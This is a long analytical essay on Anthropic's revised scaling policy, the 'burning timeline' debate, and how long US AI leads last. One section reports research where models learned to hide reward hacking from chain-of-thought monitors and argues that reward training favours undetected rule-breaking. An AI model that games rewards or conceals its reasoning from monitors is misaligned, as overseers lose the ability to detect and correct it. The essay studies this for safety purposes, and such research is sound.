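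Risk reports replaced the old pass-or-fail test. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of its models' dangers and explain whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as a body of financially disinterested trustees that can generally appoint a majority of the board.

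Outside reviewers also check Anthropic's reports, but the policy requires this only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and leaves out information that matters to its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete version of the report. Anthropic has also invited reviews before the policy required them.

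The early reviews were useful but had no automatic consequences. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Under the 2024 policy, if Anthropic itself had been unable to make this case, it would have had to strengthen its safeguards. Under version 3.0, a critical review puts public pressure on the company, but its executives still decide how to respond.

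Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a review that the company can veto gives the public less assurance than a full review under the policy, which allows reviewers to publish anything that isn't confidential.

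### The remaining duty to pause

Anthropic kept a narrower duty to pause in Appendix A of the policy, on competitors. It applies in two cases.

In the first case, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

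So Anthropic must wait if it is well ahead, or if everyone else is careful and it is not. It has no duty to wait in a close race with a careless rival, which is when it would be under the most pressure to cut corners.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances, and the later text strengthens this to "would strongly consider". The same month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to depend on whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. In July it redefined the threshold for automated research. It also stopped promising an unredacted risk report to all staff with regular clearance, and instead guaranteed one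 to at least 200 employees. The July version, 3.4, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If Anthropic paused because its safeguards were not ready, while others continued without strong safeguards, dangerous AI would still arrive, perhaps only slightly later. Anthropic would also lose access to the most capable models for its safety research, along with much of its influence over the industry and governments. In the company's words, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

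The argument depends on how rivals would respond, since a pause by a leading developer might also lead them to hurry less or give governments a reason to act. In its original policy, Anthropic relied on something like the second effect. It hoped that reaching a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which would persuade other companies and governments to require safeguards too.

It now says this largely failed. Models approached the thresholds without clearly crossing them, so Anthropic had only weak evidence to show others. The American government turned to competitiveness and economic growth. The higher levels required protections that a company might not be able to build alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security able to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably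 need help from national security agencies.

These are real problems, but the last of them is a weak reason to drop a pause condition. The condition was meant for cases where a model needed safeguards that did not exist, and it had no effect when safeguards were ready, as they were in May 2025. If Anthropic could not build the next level's safeguards alone, the old policy required it to stop. Anthropic's real objection is that stopping alone would do more harm than good, so its argument depends on what competitors would do.

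Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the missing levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected this easier option, writing that it would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and instead changed the promise openly before reaching those levels. Quietly weakening the definitions would have made the company harder to hold to account.

### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. An insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that earlier versions specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The insider conceded that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself.

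Critics say that Anthropic's staff encouraged this impression by describing the policy as binding. Private conversations are hard to check, but there is similar public evidence. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended such policies in his essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. The company was still using the phrase "public commitment" in May 2025. A reader who took these statements at face value would have expected Anthropic to stop if its safeguards fell behind, and could reasonably have supported or joined the company for that reason.

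The wording of Anthropic's explanation strengthens the critics' case. Earlier versions of its policy had warned that other developers might go ahead without adequate safeguards. But in version 3.0 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers continued, "has not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because of a forecast. It may have been right to do so, since a rule that a company expects to abandon in a crisis gives false comfort until then. But the promise was weakest just when keeping it was most likely to set Anthropic back, which is a reason to trust similar promises from other developers less.

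The policy had effects that outlasted the promise. Anthropic credits it with speeding up work on its filters, and GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Governments there have started to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But a company can meet these requirements with a framework that has no general duty to pause, so the rules do not replace the promise Anthropic withdrew.

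### The threshold of November 2026

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic reached the threshold that matters most for recursive self-improvement. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet this threshold. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI to improve at twice the rate it would without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration.

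Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so a company that achieved 81-fold growth in one year would have doubled its pace. Doubling research effort might not double the pace, because the returns to extra effort may shrink.

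In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the confidential version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

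METR, which had read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the confidential figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In Anthropic's ninefold example, a factor of two would mean 81-fold growth in a year, and 1.97 would mean roughly 76-fold. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. "Less than two" was accurate, but "about two" would have given readers a much better idea of how close the company was to a factor of two.

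According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report covered. Opinion was shifting by November. Mowshowitz reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that month that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She based this on METR's newer assessment of the company.

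Anthropic's own account changed across the documents for its public share offering. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the future models it expected rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written in the safety documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The last two statements are compatible because one concerns the direction of the company's research and the other a single model.

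Counting expected acceleration makes the threshold more useful as a warning, because by the time tests show that models are improving faster, the research behind those models is finished and the next generation may be far along. But outsiders have little to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment included its forecasts for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website.

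Reaching the threshold required Anthropic to carry out the security research, record-keeping, alignment tests and reports in its plans, some of which were already under way, but it did not require a pause. The next risk report is due by February 2027, and an outside expert will have to review it if it covers a highly capable model and omits important evidence. Anthropic has said that Mythos 5.2 is not such a model, so the review requirement may first apply to a successor. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

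The remaining duties to delay probably do not apply either. They require either clear evidence that no competitor is close to a highly capable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that is close can show that its risks are contained. The first is doubtful because GPT-6.2 Astra is a near rival to Anthropic's best models, and OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher one of its main goals. The second is hard to argue after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were adequate for AI at this level, and to stop if it could not.

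## Does building AI now use up the time that alignment needs?

The pace of AI development determines how long alignment researchers have before dangerous systems arrive. If a developer hurries through the early steps towards AGI, researchers have less time to learn how to make the last steps safe, even if the developer promises to take great care with them. Critics call using up this time "burning timeline".

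### The burning-timeline argument

Scott Alexander set out the argument in his 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten. It has four premises:

1. AI will at some point be capable enough to cause a catastrophe if nobody knows how to align it.
2. Researchers need years of work to learn how, and they have to finish before that point.
3. Companies that advance AI bring that point closer, even if the models they release are harmless.
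4. Alignment research does not speed up enough to make up for the lost years.

If all four are true, a company can do harm by building a chatbot even if the chatbot itself never hurts anyone. Alexander compared alignment researchers to environmentalists who will have solar power ready by 2045, then learn that an oil company has invented a "super-oil" that will put every major city under water by 2031. The environmentalists would be angry even if the company promised to behave well later.

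OpenAI accepts that AI could become catastrophic and that the world has to solve alignment in time. It mainly disputes that building AI now uses up the time alignment needs, because it believes that better models speed up alignment research.

To show how much time was at stake, Alexander used forecasts from Metaculus, a site that pools many people's predictions. In 2022 the forecast date for superintelligence was around 2043, which gave researchers about twenty years. After OpenAI's advances the forecast moved to 2031, which left eight years. Alexander thought this looked "kind of like an over-update", meaning that the forecasters had moved the date too far.

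The 2031 date for superintelligence has held up fairly well. A forecast from early 2026 gave a median of three years to AGI, or about 2029, which would make that date plausible. A forecast can move earlier because progress has sped up or because the forecasters learned that their old date was wrong, but only a speed-up reduces the time available for alignment.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted that OpenAI had sped anything up by more than 12 months. Suppose the speedup was 12 months and superintelligence will arrive in 2031. Without OpenAI, it would have arrived in 2032, and researchers would have had nine years instead of eight. OpenAI would have reduced their time by 11%, rather than the 60% that the raw forecasts suggest, because the other eleven years existed only in a mistaken forecast. Nobody knows the true figure, so the argument is more convincing about the direction of the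 effect than about its size.

### A simple model of alignment work

The dispute depends on how long each stage of development lasts and how much alignment progress researchers make per year in that stage, as a made-up example shows. Suppose researchers have only weak models to study for ten years, then models close to the danger level for two years. They make 1 unit of progress in each early year and 4 units in each late year, because the later models are more like the ones they need to align. Before reaching the danger level, they make 10 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 18 units of progress. The table shows how this total changes when developers speed up.

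| Illustration | Early years | Late years | Alignment work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 10 | 2 | 10 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 18 |
| Both stages take half as long | 5 | 1 | 5 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 9 |
| Only the early stage takes half as long | 5 | 2 | 5 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 13 |
| The early stage takes half as long and the late stage twice as long | 5 | 4 | 5 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 21 |

Defenders of fast early development often point out that research on stronger models is more productive. In this example it is four times as productive, but rushing through the early stage still cuts the total from 18 units to 13, because it removes five early years that were worth 5 units. To make up for that loss, developers would have to add at least one and a quarter of those years to the later stage.

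In general, building AI now helps alignment only if the late years gained produce more progress than the early years lost would have. Developers have offered reasons to expect extra late years, such as a lead over rivals that they could use later, or a smaller compute overhang (idle computing power that better methods could suddenly put to use). If AI systems can do alignment research themselves, progress per late year could also be far higher than 4.

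The model gives early and late work equal weight, although some early findings may not apply to later systems. It also keeps the number of researchers fixed, but a famous product such as ChatGPT may attract more people to the field, and the extra researchers would offset some of the lost years.

### What early models can teach

The main reply to the argument is that alignment research made little progress in its early years, close to zero per year in the terms of the model. The history of the field gives this some support. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study, and they worked mostly on theory, with a few small experiments.

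OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made a moderate version of this reply. OpenAI warned against planning in a vacuum and wrote that it would need new alignment techniques as its models became more powerful, along with tests to show when the current techniques were failing. Its example of progress was the shift from the first version of GPT-3, which only continued a text, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which it had trained to follow instructions. Nobody could have tested that training properly without a model good enough to follow instructions.

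Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that proposals to pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are completely different, "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how training goes right or wrong. In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

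On Amodei's account, then, the burning-timeline argument did not apply at first but does now. A developer that accepted his reasoning could defend its speed in 2023 but would find it hard to defend the same speed in 2026.

How much alignment progress was lost in the early years depends on how much researchers could have learned from the early models. If one late year of alignment research is as useful as 20 early ones, developers could make up for five lost early years by adding three months at the end. If early and late years are equally useful, they would have to add five years.

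The reports from 2023 do not fit Amodei's comparison with bacteria very well. The alignment researchers Alexander had spoken to said existing models already kept them fully occupied. They thought they could probably do better work on more advanced ones, but they did not see this as an overwhelming advantage and would have preferred to understand the current generation before the next one came out. One of them thought speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

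A safety researcher who replied to the post thought it had not been true even then. Researchers still did not understand how AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, or AlphaZero, a 2017 program that taught itself chess and Go, worked internally.

These are the opinions of a few unnamed people, who may have had reasons to want the field to move more slowly. They also only show that researchers had plenty to do, not that their results would help with later systems. Still, they are evidence against the claim that nobody would have known how to use the time.

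Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made a stronger claim in comments on a draft of OpenAI's plan. He agreed that safety and capability research were often connected, but thought that capabilities were far ahead of alignment. He wrote that if capability progress stopped immediately, there would be many years of alignment work to catch up on, particularly in understanding how models work inside. He expected everyone to die if the field kept the current ratio of alignment to capability progress, or even improved it slightly. OpenAI appears to have added or reworded its sentence about raising that ratio after he commented, so the promise may be partly a concession to him.

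Soares also doubted that releasing a series of weak systems would prepare anyone for problems that allow only one attempt. He expected a sharp change in what AI could do, whatever schedule a company followed. This is a problem for his own position, because it could make lessons from weak models obsolete. But the work he had in mind is more likely than most to remain useful. A method for reading a network's internal workings might carry over to a much stronger network, while a list of questions that one chatbot should refuse probably would not.

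OpenAI has a similar difficulty, since it defends gradual release as a way to learn from weaker models. If researchers can learn little about strong models from weak ones, the releases are poor preparation and there is less reason to hurry. If they can learn a lot, the years spent with weak models are more valuable, and rushing through them does more harm. OpenAI can avoid the dilemma only by saying that researchers can learn something from weak models, but learn most of it quickly. Its 2025 account of its approach to alignment described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive for future systems", which does not settle how long researchers need with each model.

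### Does it pay to learn early or late?

The economic model in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, published in November, takes into account how well early lessons last. It covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms the top experts at virtually every mental task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judges that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. The model allows one 12-month pause, in which the developer moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety research, and Gan examines when that pause should begin.

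In the simplest case, a month of pause reduces the total danger by *mA − w*, where *m* is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in the month, *A* is the danger still ahead that this knowledge will reduce, and *w* is the danger of running the current model for another month. Delaying the pause makes *A* smaller, because part of the danger will have passed. It usually makes *w* larger, because the current model will be stronger by then. So a later pause is better only if something else makes late research much more useful.

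Gan tries two such changes, separately and together. In one, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. In the other, half of what researchers learn at the start is no longer useful by the end.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts in the best month |
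|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

In this scenario, better models justify waiting only if early knowledge also goes out of date, and even then the best delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by just three percentage points. Early learning is so effective because it makes every later step safer, including those a developer would take before a late pause began.

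The result does not show that a pause in 2023 would have been worthwhile. The period Gan considers begins with systems far beyond those of 2023, when a month of safety research may have produced much less. The result is more relevant to the next few years. A developer that expects to automate its own software engineering soon, and plans to slow down only near the end, would need evidence that today's lessons will fade. How fast they fade affects the risk as well as the timing, since losing half of the early knowledge raises the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 30%.

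### Gradual release is not the same as slow release

Alexander pointed out that OpenAI's case for gradual release, as written, does not support developing AI at full speed. A company that followed it would release one model, then wait until society had adapted to it and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it before releasing the next.

OpenAI was moving much faster. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these systems, or that researchers had more than begun to study them.

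Gradual release keeps each step small, but it isn't slow unless the steps are also infrequent. A company can take very small steps and still reach AGI in a year. OpenAI's plan rules out building in secret and then releasing everything at once, but Alexander noted that many options are better than either that or going at full speed.

His alternative is too strict if taken literally. Another of his readers objected that society has not fully adapted to sugar, cars or social media, even after decades. If developers had to wait for complete adaptation, they would never release a second model. They would also never release one if they first had to learn everything from the previous model, since researchers are still studying networks more than ten years old.

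A narrower condition would avoid this problem. A developer could wait to train a stronger model until researchers can reliably detect one fault in the current model, such as cheating on tests. This would be a form of conditional scaling that tests how well researchers understand the model rather than whether it has dangerous capabilities.

The condition would have to cover training as well as release, because the burning-timeline argument is about how fast AI advances, and a company can keep advancing in private while it spaces out its products. Slower releases might still help indirectly, by attracting less money and giving rivals less to copy. But a company that trained three generations of models in the year between releases would give alignment researchers little extra time. Outsiders would also be studying models far behind the company's newest ones.

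### Has alignment kept pace?

In 2026 the leading developers suggested that alignment research was not keeping up with AI development, or soon would not. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, quotes Anthropic's view in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development so that society and alignment research could keep up. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he was concerned that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. These statements come from people with access to unreleased models, but they are not measurements, and the companies have commercial interests. The blog post calls it "pretty convenient" for Anthropic if competitors paused while its revenue kept coming in.

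Experiments give more direct evidence, though on narrower questions. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests but does nothing else correctly.

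In October 2026 Google described what happened when a training run accidentally penalised a model for mentioning such shortcuts in its reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) used the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

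The run was small and was not part of any production model. During training, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

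The two trends together are worse than either alone. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, so that it took 126 at the end. The number it mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it hid would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who read only the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, although hidden shortcuts had quadrupled.

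Avoiding the penalty may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning monitorable. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) trained models on mathematical problems and formal proofs. Even when training rewarded only task success, the reasoning became less revealing and a monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. Adding a reward for getting past the monitor made the decline faster and larger. Google's comparison run showed no such decline in talk of hacking, so the effect seems to depend on the task or the training method.

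The paper also tested a remedy, an extra reward for reasoning that carries information about the model's final output. The extra reward kept the reasoning useful to the monitor, prevented reward hacking on the mathematical problems, and substantially reduced it on the proofs.

Both results partly support Amodei. Researchers could not have run these experiments in early 2023, because developers did not release models trained to reason at length until late 2024. But the results also show why later models may need more alignment work. Written reasoning gave developers a new way to monitor their models, but developers soon had to study how training could ruin this monitoring.

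Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training by reward generally risks teaching models to break rules without being caught. Suppose a model gains 10 points by breaking a safety rule and loses 50 if a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, the expected penalty is 15 points, so the model scores higher on average by obeying. If further training teaches the model to evade the monitor until it catches only 10%, the expected penalty falls to 5, and the model scores higher by breaking the rule. More training has made the model less safe, though the rule and the penalty are unchanged. Better monitors help, but Baum expects models to learn to evade those too.

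This is an argument about incentives, and it does not show how often real training meets the condition. But if it is right, OpenAI's ratio of safety progress to capability progress is harder to raise than it sounds, because an advance in capability could undo finished safety work.

None of this evidence shows whether the ratio has gone up or down. Google's figures describe one fault over the course of one small training run, not a trend across generations of models. The numbers look bad because they count failures, but finding a failure is progress in alignment. Google now knows more about how to train its models safely than it did before the run.

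Developers measure capabilities work much more closely than alignment work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that before June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. This ratio measures effort rather than results, and the agents did very little high-level planning. But nobody has published even a rough equivalent for alignment. Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap had no alignment goal.

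Researchers may get better at measuring how training changes a model's traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a way to measure which training pressures make a trait such as deception more or less common. According to the paper, discussion of how such traits change currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

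Even a good measure of traits would not show how much safer a year of research makes the world. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Amodei believes that current models have made this research far more productive, which Gan calls "a reason for optimism, but not a number a regulator can rely on".

A developer could still test part of OpenAI's promise by repeating the same measurement on every new model, such as the share of known shortcuts that the developer's monitors miss. If that share kept rising, alignment would be falling behind on at least one problem, whatever the overall ratio was.

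## Does building faster now leave more time later?

In the staged example, alignment work rose from 18 units to 21 when the early years halved and the late years doubled. A developer can halve the early years by hurrying, but it needs another way to lengthen the late ones. Defenders of speed have suggested two. A careful developer might build up a lead over its rivals and use that time for safety work just before AI becomes dangerous. Or early research might use up the easy improvements, so that later systems could improve only as fast as companies can build new computers.

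### Saving a lead

Scott Alexander set out the argument for saving a lead in a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI's plan does not contain the argument, so he was guessing at the company's reasoning from debates he had heard. Suppose a careful developer is two years ahead of a careless one. If it stops for two years now, alignment researchers get two more years to work with weak chatbots, and then the rival catches up and starts to set the pace. If it stops just before dangerous AI arrives, researchers get two more years with systems that might be able to design new weapons. The developer can use its lead only once, so on this argument it should keep going at full speed until just before AI becomes dangerous.

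The leader can use its lead to slow down instead of stopping completely. At half speed, a two-year lead lasts four years, because the leader makes two years' worth of progress while the rival makes four. Whether it stops or slows down, the leader reaches the dangerous stage two years later than it would have at full speed.

The plan works only under four conditions. Moving faster has to put the developer ahead, rather than speed up its rivals too. The lead has to last until the dangerous stage. The developer then has to use the lead for safety work, even though it could use it to sell better products than anyone else. And the extra time at that stage has to be valuable enough to make up for the time lost earlier.

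In the staged example, hurrying removes five early years, or 5 units of alignment work, and leaves 13 units. If the plan succeeds, it adds two late years, or 8 units. With a chance *p* of success, the expected total is 13 + 8*p*, which exceeds the original 18 only if *p* is greater than 5/8, or about 63%. That is hard to achieve for a plan with several steps. If the developer had an 80% chance each of gaining the lead, keeping it and spending it on safety, the plan would succeed only 51% of the time. The expected total would be about 17 units, compared with 18 if nobody had hurried.

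### How long leads have lasted

Alexander doubted that anyone could get far enough ahead, and thought the companies' research had "just moved everyone forward together". DeepMind thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. Google, Facebook and Anthropic then had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's advances, and little-known startups released Stable Diffusion and Midjourney within months of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E.

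Companies have continued to overtake each other. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a company's position can be measured in months ahead of or behind the trend in the best scores. OpenAI was 5.7 months behind the trend in September 2024 and 1.6 months ahead of it that December. Google DeepMind went from 7.2 months behind to slightly ahead during May 2024. xAI has been as much as 11.5 months behind, but was one month behind in July 2025. If one release can reverse the order, no company can count on keeping today's lead for five years.

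These comparisons cover only released models, so they leave out any lead a company keeps private. But a private lead of a few months, like Anthropic's with Mythos, is much shorter than the two years in Alexander's example.

The American lead over China has lasted longer. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

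Other measures produce different results. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The best American model led by only 2.7% in March. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can score almost as well as the leader and still need months to catch up.

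Even a gap measured in months depends on the method, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains. Suppose the best American model scored 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The gap is eight months if it is counted from the last American model that the Chinese model beats, and two months if it is counted from the first one that it doesn't. A third method draws a straight line between the two American scores, which reaches 105 in April and gives a gap of five months.

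The release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026 tested these estimates. That week, an unnamed Anthropic executive put the company's lead over Chinese rivals at six to 12 months, according to 观察者网's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg. In the same report, Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the model-ranking site Arena, said that open models used to be six to nine months behind and might now be only two or three.

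Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, but a joint assessment by the American and British governments found otherwise, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% in the assessment, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. The gap in cyberattack ability, one of the main concerns of safety policies, was therefore much wider than general rankings suggested. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of American export controls.

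In the staged example, a seven-month lead is too short to make up for five lost early years, even if success is certain. At 4 units a year, seven late months add only 2.3 units. The table shows how the chance of success a developer needs changes with the other figures.

| Early years given up | Extra late time gained | Value of one late year, in early years | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
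| 5 | 2 years | 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 18 months | 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 7 months | 4 | Over 100%, so it never pays |
| 5 | 7 months | 10 | 86% |
| 1 | 7 months | 4 | 43% |

The last row gives the best reply for an individual company. If others would have built nearly the same systems anyway, its haste may have lost the world only one year early on, and even a short lead could be worth that. The reply is strongest for a company that barely changes the pace of the field, but such a company will also find it hard to get ahead by hurrying.

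### Who can spend the American lead?

The United States as a whole has the seven-month lead. If only one American company slows down, another overtakes it long before a Chinese company does. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could make models at or near the frontier, so several competitors would have to slow down together to use the whole lead.

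In September 2026 Amodei proposed that American companies slow down, within a limit. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him saying that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that these companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. Amodei wrote that if they slowed by more, Chinese projects would pull ahead, and might then lose control of their own systems, or keep control and use AI to dominate democracies militarily. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence for his suggestion that people in China are unconcerned about alignment.

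The average American lead is seven months, so Amodei's limit is shorter than the extra year or two he wants for alignment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) believes that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

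The lead might last longer if Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American models (distillation) and can copy or steal American methods. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *America First* makes a similar argument, based on one researcher's rough estimate of what drives Chinese progress, but calls it speculation.

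If China slowed by half a month for every month that America slowed, America could use a seven-month lead to delay for 14 months, which would meet the lower end of Amodei's range. But if China's progress depends on America's in this way, a lead is also harder to gain. If American companies sped up by a year and China picked up half of that progress, the lead would grow by only six months, and everyone would have less time. So the best evidence that a country can slow down without losing much of its lead also suggests that it gained little by speeding up.

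Theft could erase the lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Training a model on another model's outputs, known as distillation, takes time and gives an imperfect copy, but a thief who took the weights would have the model itself at once. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls a lead open to such theft "functionally illusory" because leading companies are not on track to protect their models from a hostile state.

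### Computing power as a lead

Parrack thinks the real American advantage is in computing power, where the United States is ahead by about nine to one, and that this lead is worth several years, compared with a few months for the lead in research. In November 2025, Alexander had put the ratio at ten to one in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, and equated it to a lead of one to two years.

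More computers let researchers run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as assistants, but doubling the computers does not double the speed of research, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. This is close to a square-root rule, in which four times the computing power gives twice the speed.

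By that rule, an American company that used only twice its rival's computing power for research would still progress about 1.4 times as fast as its rival. Its lead would grow by almost five months a year, and more than 40% of its research computers would be free for safety and security. If Parrack is right, the company would not have to give up its lead to do that work.

The estimate depends on conditions that may not last, including effective export controls. Parrack also considers the case where China pools its computers and the United States does not. An American company 3.5 times as large as one Chinese company might then have little advantage over several working together. Past results also suggest that an advantage in computing power only partly translates into a lead in models. Alexander estimates that Chinese developers should be one to two years behind, but their average gap has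 been seven months. Distillation and better use of scarce chips may each explain some of the difference.

A large advantage of this kind of lead for the argument is that a country can increase it without speeding up its own research. In a May 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that the task for democracies was mostly to "avoid squandering our advantage" in computing power. The Decoder reports that the company expected an American lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 if the government closed gaps in its chip controls and cracked down on distillation, and near-parity if it did not. The longer lead would match the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment, and few early years would be lost in gaining it because it would come from slowing China down.

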